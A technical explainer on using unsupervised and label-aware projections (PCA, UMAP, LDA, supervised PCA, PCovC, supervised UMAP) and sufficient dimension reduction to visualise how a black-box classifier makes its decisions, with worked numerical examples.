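# Label-aware and unsupervised dimensionality reduction for showing how a classifier decides

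## What does it mean to picture a classifier's decisions?

A classifier is a program that takes a description of something and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes. The description is a list of numbers called features, such as a loan applicant's age, income and years of schooling, or the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. Developers usually train a classifier on examples whose classes are already recorded, then run it on new cases. For an input x, a typical classifier b returns a list b(x) of class probabilities that add up to 1. The predicted class is the one with the largest probability, so if an applicant's output is 0.8 for "will repay" and 0.2 for "will default", the classifier predicts "will repay". The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. For two classes and smoothly varying probabilities, it consists of the inputs where both probabilities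 equal one half.

Many classifiers are black boxes. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, use the term for systems that hide their internal logic from the user. *An Interpretable Probabilistic Approach for Demystifying Black-box Predictive Models* (2020) also applies the term to models whose internals are known but which no human can understand, such as a neural network with millions of weights that anyone can read. In both cases, an outsider can still feed in inputs and record the outputs.

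An analyst can make sense of such a record by plotting it. Dimensionality reduction, or projection, maps inputs with many features to points with few coordinates, usually two. The set of points is an embedding, and the space it lies in is the latent space. The analyst colours the points by class and looks at how the classes are arranged.

### From two features to hundreds

A classifier with two features needs no projection. *DeepView* (Schulz, Hinder and Hammer, 2019) describes the standard procedure, which is to run the classifier at each point on a grid covering the area around the data and colour the background by the predicted class and its certainty. The boundary appears as a curve between two colours. A grid with 100 points along each axis takes 10,000 runs, and the result is exact up to the resolution of the grid.

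The same grid over ten features would take 100¹⁰ runs, or a hundred billion billion. For an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, the number of runs would be a 1 followed by 1,568 zeros. Even if a computer could finish them, the full boundary could not be drawn, because it is in general a surface of 783 dimensions rather than the line or curve that two features give. An analyst can fix 782 of the pixels, vary the other two and draw that slice exactly, but the slice does not show what happens when any of the fixed pixels changes.

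Schulz and colleagues point out that no map between spaces of different dimension is one-to-one and continuous in both directions. A projection of the whole input space to the plane must therefore either place different inputs at the same point or separate close neighbours. Projection methods differ in which information they lose. Two that recur throughout this subject are principal component analysis (PCA) and UMAP. In their ordinary form both are unsupervised, meaning they use only the input features. Label-aware variants also use class information to place the points.

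### PCA: the directions of greatest variance

PCA looks at the data from the direction that shows the most spread. Take n inputs, subtract each feature's average, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix X. The covariance matrix

Σ = (1/n) XᵀX

has the variance of each feature on its diagonal and the covariances between features everywhere else. If u is a direction of length 1, the inputs projected onto it have variance uᵀΣu. PCA takes the u that makes this number as large as possible. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, derive the solution in a few lines: the best u must satisfy

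Σu = λu,

so u is an eigenvector of Σ, a direction that the matrix stretches without turning. The variance along it is the stretching factor λ, the eigenvalue. The first principal component uses the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, the next component uses the eigenvector with the next largest, and so on, each at right angles to those before. A two-dimensional PCA plot places input x at the coordinates u₁ᵀx and u₂ᵀx. Its usual quality score is the share of the total variance it keeps, (λ₁ + λ₂) divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

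The share of variance that two components keep varies widely between datasets. Jolliffe and Cadima plot 88 fossil teeth with nine measurements each, and two components keep more than 95%. The axes are also easy to interpret, since one represents overall size and the other an aspect of shape. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) applies PCA to 485,900 paragraphs of the Simple English Wikipedia, each represented by 768 numbers from a language model. Two components keep only 6.6%, and the plot is a blur.

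### UMAP: a graph of neighbours laid flat

UMAP gives up large distances in order to keep neighbourhoods. McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, describe it in two stages. The algorithm starts by finding the k nearest neighbours of every input xᵢ and linking xᵢ to each neighbour xⱼ with the weight

pᵢⱼ = exp(−max(0, d(xᵢ, xⱼ) − ρᵢ) / σᵢ),

where d is the distance between the inputs and ρᵢ is the distance from xᵢ to its nearest neighbour. The nearest neighbour thus always gets weight 1, however far away it is, and the weights fall off from there. The scale σᵢ takes whatever value makes the k weights add up to log₂ k, which is 4 when k is 16. Every input ends up with the same total weight on its outgoing links, in crowded and empty regions alike. Since xᵢ may rank xⱼ as a neighbour without the reverse holding, UMAP merges the two directions into one weight,

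wᵢⱼ = pᵢⱼ + pⱼᵢ − pᵢⱼpⱼᵢ.

This is the probability that at least one of two independent links exists. Two links of 0.5 give 0.75.

In the layout stage each input gets a latent point zᵢ. The similarity of two latent points is

qᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + a‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²ᵇ),

with constants a and b that depend on how tightly the user lets points pack. UMAP then moves the points to reduce the cross-entropy between the two sets of weights, which comes down to minimising

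−Σ [wᵢⱼ log qᵢⱼ + (1 − wᵢⱼ) log(1 − qᵢⱼ)].

The term with wᵢⱼ is small when strongly linked inputs lie close together, and the other term is small when unlinked inputs lie far apart. De Bodt and colleagues compare the process to a physical system in which neighbours attract, all points repel, and the points move until the forces balance.

UMAP plots need more careful reading than PCA plots. The axes have no meaning of their own, as McInnes and colleagues acknowledge, and the algorithm can turn noise into apparent structure, especially in small samples. The gaps between clusters also don't measure how different the groups are. For example, in the human genetic data that de Bodt and colleagues examine, a child with parents from different continents may be placed inside one ancestry cluster even though its genome belongs between two.

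### Keeping 99% of the variance and none of the decision

Neither method involves a classifier, and this can matter a lot. For example, suppose inputs have two independent features, x₁ and x₂, which follow bell curves centred on zero with standard deviations 10 and 1, and the model puts an input in class A when x₂ is positive and in class B when it is negative. The decision boundary is the horizontal line x₂ = 0, and x₁ has no effect on the decision.

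Suppose we reduce this to one dimension with PCA. The features are independent, so the covariance matrix is diagonal, with entries 100 and 1. These are also its eigenvalues, so the first component is x₁. It keeps 100/101 of the variance, about 99%, which is high by the usual measure, but it discards x₂, the only feature the model uses. The inputs (3, 0.5) and (3, −0.5) belong to different classes but land on the same latent point. Anyone who tries to guess the model's class from the latent coordinate will be right half the time. The decision boundary runs parallel to the x₁ axis, so its projection covers the entire latent line. Projecting onto x₂ instead would preserve all of the model's decisions while keeping less than 1% of the variance.

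Jolliffe and Cadima warn that PCA's components change with the units of measurement. If x₂ is a length in metres, converting it to centimetres raises its standard deviation to 100 and its variance to 10,000. The first component then switches to x₂, and the plot keeps 99% of the variance and all of the decisions, even though the classifier's rule has not changed. The common remedy is to standardise, dividing each feature by its standard deviation. Here that makes both variances 1, which leaves PCA with no basis for choosing one direction over another.

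UMAP has a different weakness in the same setting because its link weights depend only on distances between inputs. If an input near the boundary has two equally distant neighbours on opposite sides of it, the outgoing links to both have the same weight, and the layout draws both neighbours towards the input.

Real data behave this way too. In *Interpretable Visualizations of Data Spaces for Classification Problems*, Jorgensen, Lin and colleagues (2025) used PCA to make a two-dimensional map of X-ray spectra from 769 sulphur-containing molecules, then tested how well a simple classifier could predict three chemical properties from the map. It predicted the sulphur's oxidation state perfectly and the type of bond correctly 87% of the time, but it was right only 48% of the time on whether the sulphur belonged to an aromatic ring system, a yes-or-no question. All three tests used the same map,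 so how good a picture it was depended on which classification the viewer had in mind, and PCA had no information about that.

### True labels and model outputs

The 48% measures agreement with chemical facts about the molecules, not with any black box. Picturing a classifier involves two class signals. The true labels are the classes recorded in the dataset, and the model outputs are the classes or class probabilities that the classifier assigns. They differ wherever the classifier makes a mistake.

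Guidotti and colleagues recount the case of an image classifier for telling wolves from husky dogs that relied entirely on snow in the background to identify a wolf. A photograph of a husky standing in snow would have the true label "husky" and the model output "wolf". If an analyst arranges and colours the photographs by true label, with huskies on the left and wolves on the right, the snowy husky appears among the other huskies and in the same colour. A viewer who sees two tidy groups could easily conclude that the model distinguishes the animals correctly. The plot shows the dataset accurately but hides the model's error, which is the best clue to how the model works.

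Colouring the same points by model output would make the error visible again, as a dot coloured "wolf" among the huskies. Arranging the points by model output instead would place the photograph among the wolves, and the viewer would need colours for the true labels to see that it shows a husky. A plot can show both the true labels and the model's output, provided its caption states which set the positions and which set the colours.

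The choice between showing true labels and showing a model's predictions matters more when the model makes more errors. If a model classifies 90% of inputs correctly, an arrangement that sorts them perfectly by true label contradicts the model on the other 10%, which are often the cases an investigator most wants to see. In *Explanations Go Linear*, Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues (2025) trained three widely used tree-based classifiers on 18 public datasets and scored them against the true labels with macro-F1, an average over classes in which 1 is perfect. On a breast-cancer dataset, the scores ran from 0.97 to 0.99, so the predictions nearly matched the true labels. On a wine dataset with seven classes, the scores were 0.42 to 0.43, so a picture of the true labels would be a poor guide to any of the three models.

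Research on explanation has long distinguished accuracy from fidelity. Guidotti and colleagues use accuracy for agreement with the real classes, and fidelity for how well an interpretable model imitates the black box, even where the black box is wrong. A picture of a classifier's decisions needs fidelity. People also make the opposite mistake. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) describes business researchers who report findings about how features affect a model's predictions as findings about real outcomes.

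### Two demands that can conflict

People want a projection of a classifier's inputs to place similar inputs near each other, so that a position in the picture reveals something about the input. They also want it to place inputs that the model treats alike near each other, so that the picture reveals something about the model. Piaggesi and colleagues measure both properties with triplets, checking which of two inputs is closer to a third. Feature preservation is the percentage of triplets for which the same input is closer in both the latent space and the original input space. Decision preservation is the percentage for which the same input is closer in both the latent space and the model outputs, where the distance between two inputs is the difference between their class probabilities. Decision preservation therefore depends on the probabilities rather than the predicted classes. Two inputs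 with probabilities 0.49 and 0.51 count as close even though the decision boundary runs between them, while inputs with probabilities 0.51 and 0.99 count as far apart even though they are in the same class.

A single triplet from the two-feature example shows that the demands can be incompatible. The model puts the inputs (0, 0.5) and (8, 0.5) in class A and (1, −0.5) in class B. Measured by features, (0, 0.5) is much closer to the class B input, at a distance of 1.4, than to the other class A input, at a distance of 8. Measured by the model's decisions, it is closer to the other class A input, at a distance of zero. An embedding has to put one of them nearer, so it makes an error on one of the two measures. Extra latent dimensions would not help, because the disagreement already exists between the inputs and the outputs.

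de Bodt and colleagues state the general condition: faithfulness to the data and separation of the classes may pull apart when the most prominent structure in the data does not come from the classes. Where it does, as with the oxidation states of sulphur, one picture can serve both purposes.

Dropping one of the demands does not solve the problem. An embedding can easily preserve decisions perfectly by placing every input at its own class probabilities, z = b(x), because the order of latent distances then matches the order of output differences exactly. But two loan applicants with the same 30% chance of default would fall on the same point, even if one is at risk because of a low income and the other because of a short credit history. Schulz and colleagues raise this objection to measuring distance by outputs alone. The viewer would learn which applicants the model treats alike, which was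 already clear from the list of outputs, but nothing about their incomes or credit histories.

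## How do projection methods make use of labels?

Label-aware projections avoid that collapse because they still compute each position from the input's features and use the class signal only to adjust how much each feature or neighbour counts. Researchers designed most of these methods for true labels, but each can use model outputs instead with small changes to the formulas.

The label-aware methods in common use need labels only during fitting and place later inputs by their features. They can therefore show a new loan applicant whose outcome has not yet been recorded.

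### Linear discriminant analysis

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936, looks for a direction along which the classes lie far apart compared with their own widths. Let class r contain nᵣ inputs with average mᵣ, and let m be the average of all inputs. Jorgensen and colleagues write the two quantities as scatter matrices. The between-class matrix is

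B = Σᵣ nᵣ(mᵣ − m)(mᵣ − m)ᵀ,

and the within-class matrix is

W = Σᵣ Σᵢ (xᵢ − mᵣ)(xᵢ − mᵣ)ᵀ,

where i runs over the inputs in class r. For a single direction u, LDA maximises the ratio

J(u) = uᵀBu / uᵀWu.

The numerator is the spread of the class averages along u, and the denominator is the spread of the inputs around their own class average. Setting the derivative to zero gives Bu = λWu, which is PCA's eigenvalue problem with an extra matrix on the right. The eigenvalue λ equals the ratio, so the first axis is the eigenvector with the largest λ.

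With c classes, LDA has at most c − 1 useful axes. The deviations mᵣ − m sum to zero when weighted by class size, so they span at most c − 1 dimensions, and the ratio is zero along any direction perpendicular to all of them. LDA can give up to nine axes for the ten digits of MNIST, but only one for a yes-or-no classification, so a two-dimensional plot then needs a second axis from another source.

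In the two-feature example, where the class depends only on the sign of x₂, LDA finds the right feature. The upper half of a standard bell curve averages 0.80 and the lower half −0.80, so the class averages are (0, 0.80) and (0, −0.80). Within each class x₁ still has variance 100, while x₂ has variance 0.36. For a direction (u₁, u₂) the ratio is

0.64u₂² / (100u₁² + 0.36u₂²).

The ratio that LDA maximizes equals 1.75 along x₂ and zero along x₁. Halfway between the two axes it is only 0.006, because the spread of x₁ is much larger than the gap between the classes. Unlike PCA, LDA picks x₂ whatever the units, since a change of units multiplies the numerator and denominator of the ratio along x₂ by the same factor.

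A new input x lands at uᵀ(x − m). The calculation is the same as in PCA and takes no label.

### Supervised PCA by screening features

A simpler way to bring labels into PCA is to discard the features that have little to do with them. The idea comes from cancer research. Bair and Tibshirani (2004), in *Semi-Supervised Methods to Predict Patient Survival from Gene Expression Data*, combined gene measurements with clinical records such as survival times to find subtypes of cancer that nobody had identified before. Ghojogh and Crowley (2019), in *Unsupervised and Supervised Principal Component Analysis*, set out the resulting recipe for classes. Write the values of feature j across all inputs as a column fⱼ and the labels as a column y of numbers. The feature's score is

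sⱼ = fⱼᵀy / ‖fⱼ‖.

The analyst ranks the features by score, keeps the top q, and runs ordinary PCA on those. The ranking should use absolute values because a feature that falls as the label rises is as informative as one that rises with it.

Suppose the two-feature example has 100 inputs, with the classes coded as 1 and −1. The score of x₂ is about 8, while the score of x₁ varies by chance and usually falls between −2 and 2, so x₂ ranks first. If the analyst keeps only the top feature, the projection is x₂, but if they keep both, the method is the same as plain PCA and returns x₁. The labels affect only the screening, so the projection depends on the cutoff.

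A new input goes through the same steps, with the discarded features deleted and the rest multiplied by the PCA directions.

### Supervised PCA by dependence on the labels

Barshan and colleagues proposed a different supervised PCA in 2011, which uses the labels to choose the direction itself. It relies on the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of how strongly two variables depend on each other. To compute it, one makes two tables of similarities between inputs, one based on their latent positions and one based on their labels, and checks whether the same pairs score high in both. A function that fills such a table is called a kernel. In the notation of Ghojogh and Crowley,

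HSIC = tr(K_z H K H) / (n − 1)²,

where K_z holds the latent similarities, K holds the label similarities, H is a matrix that subtracts averages, and tr adds up the diagonal of the product.

For latent similarity the method uses the product zᵢzⱼ of two latent coordinates, which is positive when both inputs fall on the same side of the centre. For label similarity the usual choice is the delta kernel, which is 1 if two inputs share a class and 0 if they don't. With centred inputs X and z = Xu, maximising HSIC means maximising

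uᵀXᵀKXu = Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ,

and the best u is the leading eigenvector of XᵀKX. Ghojogh and Crowley point out that ordinary PCA is a special case. If K is the identity matrix, so that each input resembles only itself, XᵀKX becomes XᵀX, which is the covariance matrix up to a constant.

With the delta kernel the sum is easy to simplify. Only pairs from the same class count, so the objective adds up the latent coordinates within each class and squares the total. Two classmates at 2 and 3 contribute 25, while two classmates at 2 and −3 contribute 1. Since the total for class r is nᵣ times its average latent coordinate, the objective is

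Σᵣ nᵣ²(uᵀ(mᵣ − m))².

This is nearly the numerator of LDA's ratio, with extra weight for large classes and no denominator. Like LDA, it gives at most c − 1 useful axes, where c is the number of classes. For two classes, the best direction runs from one class average to the other.

In the two-feature example, the exact class averages differ by 0 in x₁ and by 1.6 in x₂, so the dependence method picks x₂, as LDA does. But in a sample of 50 inputs per class, chance typically makes the averages of x₁ differ by about 2, because x₁ varies so widely. The line between the class averages then points along (2, 1.6), closer to x₁ than x₂, and the sign of the latent coordinate matches the class only about 53% of the time. LDA divides each difference by the variance within the classes, which gives the direction (0.02, 4.4) for the same sample and a match more than 98% of the time. Standardising the features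 first raises the dependence method's match rate to about 96%.

The method's objective neither rewards spread within a class, as PCA does, nor penalises it, as LDA does. *Covariance Supervised Principal Component Analysis* (2025) criticises the method because its latent points do not capture the variability of the data as PCA's would. Jorgensen and colleagues add that it can overrepresent directions that are probably noise and correlate with the classes only because features correlate with each other.

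Despite its name, this version of the criterion does not detect every kind of dependence between the features and the class. *Covariance Supervised Principal Component Analysis* states that when the kernels are "universal", meaning rich enough to pick up any pattern, HSIC is zero only for independent variables. The product zᵢzⱼ is not a universal kernel. Suppose class A contains the inputs where x₁ and x₂ have the same sign and class B contains the rest. The class depends on the features, but both class averages are zero, so the objective is zero in every direction. LDA's numerator is also zero, and both screening scores are zero on average. Ghojogh and Crowley derive a kernel version that can find patterns of this kind by replacing products of features with a richer similarity between inputs.

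The linear version projects new inputs simply by multiplying them by u, while the kernel version requires their similarity to every training input.

### Principal covariates classification

The methods described so far either keep the spread of the data or separate the classes. Principal covariates classification (PCovC), which Jorgensen and colleagues proposed in 2025, lets the analyst choose a mix of these two goals. It adapts a 1992 technique for predicting continuous quantities.

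PCovC starts by training an ordinary linear classifier on the labels. The classifier multiplies the inputs by a matrix of weights V to get a score for each class, E = XV, and then turns the scores into a predicted class. Jorgensen and colleagues call these scores the evidence. PCovC looks for latent coordinates T = XP that minimise

ℓ = α‖X − TR‖² + (1 − α)‖E − TQ‖².

Here R reconstructs the inputs and Q predicts the evidence, both from the latent coordinates. Each term is a sum of squared errors, and the mixing parameter α sets the weight of each term.

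The labels enter only through the evidence, because class numbers are arbitrary. If the three species in Iris, a classic dataset of flower measurements, had the labels 0, 1 and 2, a squared error would treat the third species as twice as far from the first as the second is. Swapping in a classifier's own loss would avoid that but would often leave no direct formula for the answer. With the evidence, the solution comes from the eigenvectors of

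G = αXXᵀ + (1 − α)EEᵀ.

Each entry of G blends the similarity of two inputs' features with the similarity of their class scores.

At α = 1, PCovC ignores the evidence and is plain PCA. At α = 0, it uses only the evidence, and if the latent space has as many dimensions as the evidence, it can relearn the classifier's weights, so that the plot shows little besides the scores. For two classes, Jorgensen and colleagues suggest a small α, such as 0.05, which gives one axis close to the classifier's decision and lets the other show variation unrelated to it. For balanced classes with inputs and evidence on the same scale, they suggest 0.5, and otherwise the value that gives the lowest loss on held-out data. A map of three or more classes needs at least as many dimensions as classes to reproduce the evidence in full, so a two-dimensional plot of ten digits will always lose some of it.

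The two-feature example shows why the scale matters. If both features are standardised and the classifier's evidence is x₂ itself, the two candidate axes have eigenvalues in the ratio α for x₁ to 1 for x₂. PCA ranks them equally, but any α below 1 puts x₂ first and keeps x₁ as the second axis. With the raw features, the ratio is 100α to 1, so x₂ comes first only if α is below 0.01. Jorgensen and colleagues therefore ask for evidence with a variance similar to that of the inputs.

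The PCovC paper makes several criticisms of LDA. With two classes, LDA gives a one-dimensional map, on which two molecules at the same position can differ in every other respect. It discards directions in which the class averages do not differ, and with them much of the variation inside each class. The paper argues that this packs the training points too tightly into their classes and leads LDA to overfit. LDA also cannot handle several classifications at once, whereas PCovC can add up the evidence from, say, three toxicity tests of the same molecules and draw one map.

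The first objection to LDA concerns visualisation rather than classification. Jorgensen and colleagues themselves explain that if classes are bell-shaped with equal covariance, as LDA assumes, the discarded directions do not help tell the classes apart. A viewer may still want to see those directions because they show what the classifier ignores. The overfitting objection applies to plain LDA, and regularised versions exist.

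To place new inputs, PCovC needs a matrix P that works on features alone. Let U hold the leading eigenvectors of G and Λ their eigenvalues. The training coordinates are T = GUΛ^(−1/2), and substituting E = XV into G lets us take X out as a common factor:

P = (αXᵀ + (1 − α)VEᵀ)UΛ^(−1/2).

Projecting a new input x to xᵀP requires no label or further training, because the evidence is a linear function of the inputs.

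### Supervised UMAP

Supervised UMAP uses labels to change the graph of neighbours, but does not change the features. Ghosh and Kirby (2020) note in *Supervised Dimensionality Reduction and Visualization Using Centroid-Encoder* that the original presentation of UMAP was unsupervised and that the supervised option comes from the software. The code of that software, the Python package umap-learn, is therefore the best guide to what the method does.

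The package first builds the ordinary UMAP graph from the features, including the merged weights wᵢⱼ. It then multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on the two labels:

- 1 if the labels match,
- e^(−f) if they differ,
- e^(−1), or 0.37, if either input has no label, which the user marks as −1.

This is equivalent to combining the neighbour graph with a second graph in which pairs of points in the same class have weight 1 and other pairs have weight e^(−f). The penalty f is 2.5 / (1 − t), where t is the target weight. At the default t = 0.5, f is 5 and e^(−5) is about 0.0067, so an edge between points in different classes loses more than 99% of its weight.

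umap-learn's *Source code for umap.umap_* shows two further steps. The program divides each input's weights by the largest of them, so that every input again has at least one neighbour with weight 1. It then merges the two directions of each edge a second time, by the same rule as before.

Suppose an edge joins two inputs from different classes, and each input's nearest neighbour belongs to its own class. If both directed links have weight 0.5, the first merge gives the edge a weight of 0.75. The factor then reduces this to 0.75 × 0.0067 = 0.0051. Dividing by the largest weight changes nothing, because the edge to each input's nearest neighbour still has weight 1. The second merge gives 0.0051 + 0.0051 − 0.0051² = 0.010. If the two inputs had shared a class, the edge would have kept its weight of 0.75, and the second merge would have raised it to 0.94.

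These numbers determine how often the layout stage pulls the two points together. For up to 10,000 inputs, the program makes 500 passes by default and uses each edge a number of times proportional to its weight. Ordinary UMAP would use this edge about 375 times. Supervised UMAP uses it 5 times if it crosses between classes and 469 times if it doesn't. The program drops edges too weak to be used even once, which under the same conditions includes any between-class edge with an original weight below about 0.15.

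If an input has no classmates among its neighbours, however, the penalty shrinks all its edges equally, and dividing by the largest restores them. An edge of 0.75 returns to 0.75, as if there were no labels. A mislabelled or very unusual input can therefore stay among its neighbours from another class. In umap-learn's *UMAP for Supervised Dimension Reduction and Metric Learning*, which uses 70,000 small pictures of clothing, ordinary UMAP mixes coats, shirts and pullovers, while the supervised version separates the ten classes cleanly except for a few points that sit outside their own class. The restored edges probably account for some of these stray points.

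The procedure also never adds edges, so two groups of points from the same class that are not neighbours in feature space get no new attraction and may remain separate clusters.

Other descriptions of the method do not quite match the code. umap-learn's *UMAP API Guide* says that a target weight of 0 weights "predominantly on data", but f is then still 2.5, and the between-class edge in the example falls from 0.75 to 0.12. To get the unsupervised layout, the user has to leave the labels out. *A Comparative Study of UMAP and Other Dimensionality Reduction Methods* (Zhang, Ding and Jin, 2026) applies the label factor before the first merge and leaves out the rescaling. By its formula the same edge ends at 0.0067 instead of 0.010, a minor difference, but the edges of an input surrounded by another class would stay weak.

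For new inputs, umap-learn has a separate function that takes only features. It finds the nearest training inputs, starts the new point at a weighted average of their latent positions, and then adjusts it while the training points stay fixed. The search for neighbours uses the original distance, although the documentation presents the method as metric learning, in which the program learns a better measure of distance from the labels. The labels affect a new point only through where the training points lie, so a new shirt that looks like a T-shirt may land among the T-shirts. In the clothing example, the main confusions among the 10,000 new pictures were of this kind, with some T-shirts among the shirts and some pullovers among the coats.

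Ghosh and Kirby's centroid-encoder avoids the neighbour search. It is a neural network that reduces each input to two or three numbers and is trained to output, from those numbers, the average of all inputs in the same class. After training, the first half of the network is an explicit function that maps any input to those numbers.

### Replacing true labels with model outputs

To visualize a black-box model with any of these methods, an analyst can use the model's predictions as the labels. This can produce a very different projection from the one the true labels give. Suppose the true labels in the two-feature example follow the sign of x₁, while the model still classifies by the sign of x₂. With the true labels, LDA projects the data onto x₁, the feature the model should have learned to use. If the analyst uses the model's predictions instead, LDA projects the data onto x₂, which is the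 feature the model learned to use.

Using a model's outputs as labels has practical advantages over using recorded outcomes. The model can label any input, so the analyst can fit the projection to any available unlabelled inputs. A typical classifier also gives identical inputs the same output, even though two applicants with identical forms may have different recorded outcomes.

When LDA uses the model's predictions as labels, each class average is the average of the inputs that the model assigns to that class, and the limit of c − 1 axes counts only the classes that the model predicts. If the model gives every input the same class, LDA has nothing to separate. This can happen when one class is rare. In one of Jorgensen and colleagues' tests, a simple classifier trained on a PCA map of molecules labeled all of them non-toxic.

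Using predicted classes as labels also discards the classifier's probabilities. LDA can use some of that information if the probabilities are divided into intervals and each interval is treated as a class. This is essentially sliced inverse regression, a method for continuous outcomes that Zhang and colleagues include in their comparison. Feature screening can use the probability of one class directly as the column y. However, a feature the model never uses will still score well if it is correlated with one the model does use.

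Dependence-maximising PCA can use the full list of probabilities by changing the label kernel. A common choice is

Kᵢⱼ = exp(−‖b(xᵢ) − b(xⱼ)‖² / 2σ²),

where σ sets how quickly similarity falls off. Consider three inputs with probabilities of 0.49, 0.51 and 0.99 for the first of two classes. The delta kernel gives the first two a similarity of 0, because the boundary runs between them, and the last two a similarity of 1. With σ = 0.5, the new kernel gives 0.998 and 0.40. This matches decision preservation much better, since that measure also compares probabilities. The cost is that the analyst has to choose σ, and *Covariance Supervised Principal Component Analysis* warns that the results depend on it.

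PCovC uses the outputs of its own linear classifier rather than those of the black box. The choice of classifier affects the map. Jorgensen and colleagues got four different maps from four linear classifiers trained on the same Iris labels. They also say that the evidence can come from elsewhere, as long as it reflects how likely each class is and has a suitable scale. An analyst can therefore put the black box's probabilities in E. The formula for new inputs then no longer holds exactly, because a black box is rarely a linear function of its inputs and there is no weight matrix V to factor out. The analyst can fit a V that approximates the probabilities, but the map will omit any decision rule that a linear function can't capture.

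Supervised UMAP weakens the edges between points with different labels, so if it is given predicted classes instead of true ones, it weakens the edges that cross the model's decision boundary. Suppose the husky in the snow, which the model classifies as a wolf, has both huskies and wolves among its neighbours. True labels would weaken its links to the wolves, while predicted labels would weaken its links to the huskies. The package also accepts continuous targets such as probabilities. It builds a second neighbour graph from the target values and, by default, multiplies the weights of the two graphs. Zhang and colleagues warn that this can overfit, and suggest dividing the values into intervals and treating each interval as a class. But the penalty is the same for any two different classes, so with a cut at 0.5, UMAP would weaken an edge between inputs with probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51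 as much as one between inputs with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99.

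## When does a projection keep the information a decision depends on?

If a model classifies by x₂ alone, a projection can drop x₁ without losing any information the decision depends on. Most models use several features in combination, and sufficient dimension reduction, a branch of statistics, works out which combinations a projection has to keep. Statisticians developed it for predicting recorded responses, which contain noise, but the outputs of a black box usually contain none, which makes part of the theory simpler.

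### The central subspace

Take d directions and stack them as the columns of a matrix U, so that Uᵀx is the list of an input's d latent coordinates. The directions are sufficient for a response y if someone who knows Uᵀx would learn nothing more about y from the rest of x. In symbols,

y ⊥ x | Uᵀx,

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". The full set of features always passes this test, so what matters is how few directions can pass it. Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues (2021), in *Sufficient Dimension Reduction for High-Dimensional Regression and Low-Dimensional Embedding*, define the central subspace as the intersection of all the subspaces that pass. If the intersection passes too, it is the smallest sufficient subspace. This is certain when the inputs fill a convex region, meaning one without dents or holes.

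For a function without noise, the definition reduces to something more concrete. Glaws, Constantine and Cook (2017), in *Inverse regression for ridge recovery*, prove that the test holds exactly when

b(x) = g(Uᵀx)

for some function g. Moving an input at right angles to all the columns of U then never changes the output. A linear projection therefore loses nothing about a classifier's outputs exactly when its axes span the central subspace, with or without extra directions.

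The form of the model often limits the size of this subspace. Logistic regression needs one direction, because its probability depends on a single weighted sum. A decision tree that splits on five features needs at most five. A neural network whose first layer computes 100 weighted sums of 784 input pixels needs at most 100, because the later layers receive only those sums, but 100 directions are still far too many to plot.

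Fewer directions may do if the analyst only wants to keep the predicted class. Boonstra, Kim and Young (2025), in *Subspace Ordering for Maximum Response Preservation in Sufficient Dimension Reduction*, distinguish the central subspace from the central discriminant subspace, which is the smallest one that preserves the most probable class. Suppose a model gives class A the probability

b(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x₂ · exp(x₁))).

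The predicted class depends only on the sign of x₂, but x₁ controls how confident the model is. At x₂ = 1, the probability is 0.73 when x₁ = 0 and 0.94 when x₁ = 1. Plotting x₂ alone keeps every predicted class but loses much of the information about the probability, a loss that would count in measuring decision preservation.

The central subspace also depends on which inputs the analyst studies. If a lending model has one rule for applicants under 25 and another for everyone else, an analyst who samples pensioners will find only the directions that the second rule depends on.

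### Why low-variance components can matter

The first k principal components keep all the information a model's outputs depend on exactly when their span contains the central subspace. PCA doesn't ensure this, because it uses only the variation in the inputs. David Cox raised this objection in 1968. By 1982, textbooks had begun to recommend dropping low-variance components, on the view that nature is "tricky, but not downright mean". *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression* (Jolliffe, 1982) collected cases to show that the problem occurs in practice.

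In one of Jolliffe's examples, the task was to predict the height of the cloud base at Cardiff Airport. Cloud height depends on humidity, and one measure of humidity is the gap between the air temperature and the dewpoint, the temperature at which the air would be saturated. The two temperatures rise and fall together, so their difference varies much less than their sum. In data from 1966 to 1973, which also included the sea temperature, the last principal component was roughly this difference. It held only 0.4% of the variance but was easily the best predictor of cloud height. In a chemical engineering example with nine variables, one of the six useful components held only 0.06% of the variance.

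Standardising the features doesn't remove the problem. The principal components of two standardised features with correlation r are their sum and their difference, with variances in the ratio 1 + r to 1 − r. At r = 0.95, the difference accounts for only 2.5% of the variance, but a model that decides by which feature is larger depends entirely on that difference.

### Why leading components often work anyway

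Analysts nevertheless often find that the leading components predict the response well. Li (2007), in *Comment*, asked whether this would happen even if the relation between inputs and response were independent of the shape of the data. Li drew random covariance matrices for two features and, independently, random linear rules. The response correlated more strongly with the first component than with the second in 65% of cases under one way of drawing the matrices and 73.5% under another.

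Artemiou and Li (2009), in *On Principal Components and Regression*, then proved a general version. Jones and Artemiou (2020), in *On principal components regression with hilbertian predictors*, restate the theorem with its assumptions. The response y equals βᵀx plus independent noise. The weights β are random, independent of the inputs and their covariance matrix, and have some chance of falling in any region of possible values. The covariance matrix is also random, and no pairing of variances with directions is favoured. Under these conditions, a higher-ranked principal component is more likely than not to correlate more strongly with y than a lower-ranked one.

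A stronger assumption gives the exact probability. *Rejoinder* (2007) contains a formula for the squared correlation between y and the first component, which for any component i reads

ρᵢ² = (βᵀuᵢ)²λᵢ / (σ² + Σⱼ(βᵀuⱼ)²λⱼ),

where uᵢ and λᵢ are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues from PCA and σ² is the variance of the noise. The denominator is the same for every component, so component i wins against component j when |βᵀuᵢ|√λᵢ is larger than |βᵀuⱼ|√λⱼ. If β is equally likely to point in any direction, the ratio of βᵀuⱼ to βᵀuᵢ follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails. The probability that component i wins is then

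(2/π) arctan √(λᵢ/λⱼ),

a result that Jones and Artemiou credit to Ni (2011). It equals one half when the variances are equal, 0.70 when one is four times the other and 0.94 when the ratio is 100. Averaged over Li's first way of drawing the matrices, the formula gives 0.64, which fits the simulated 65%.

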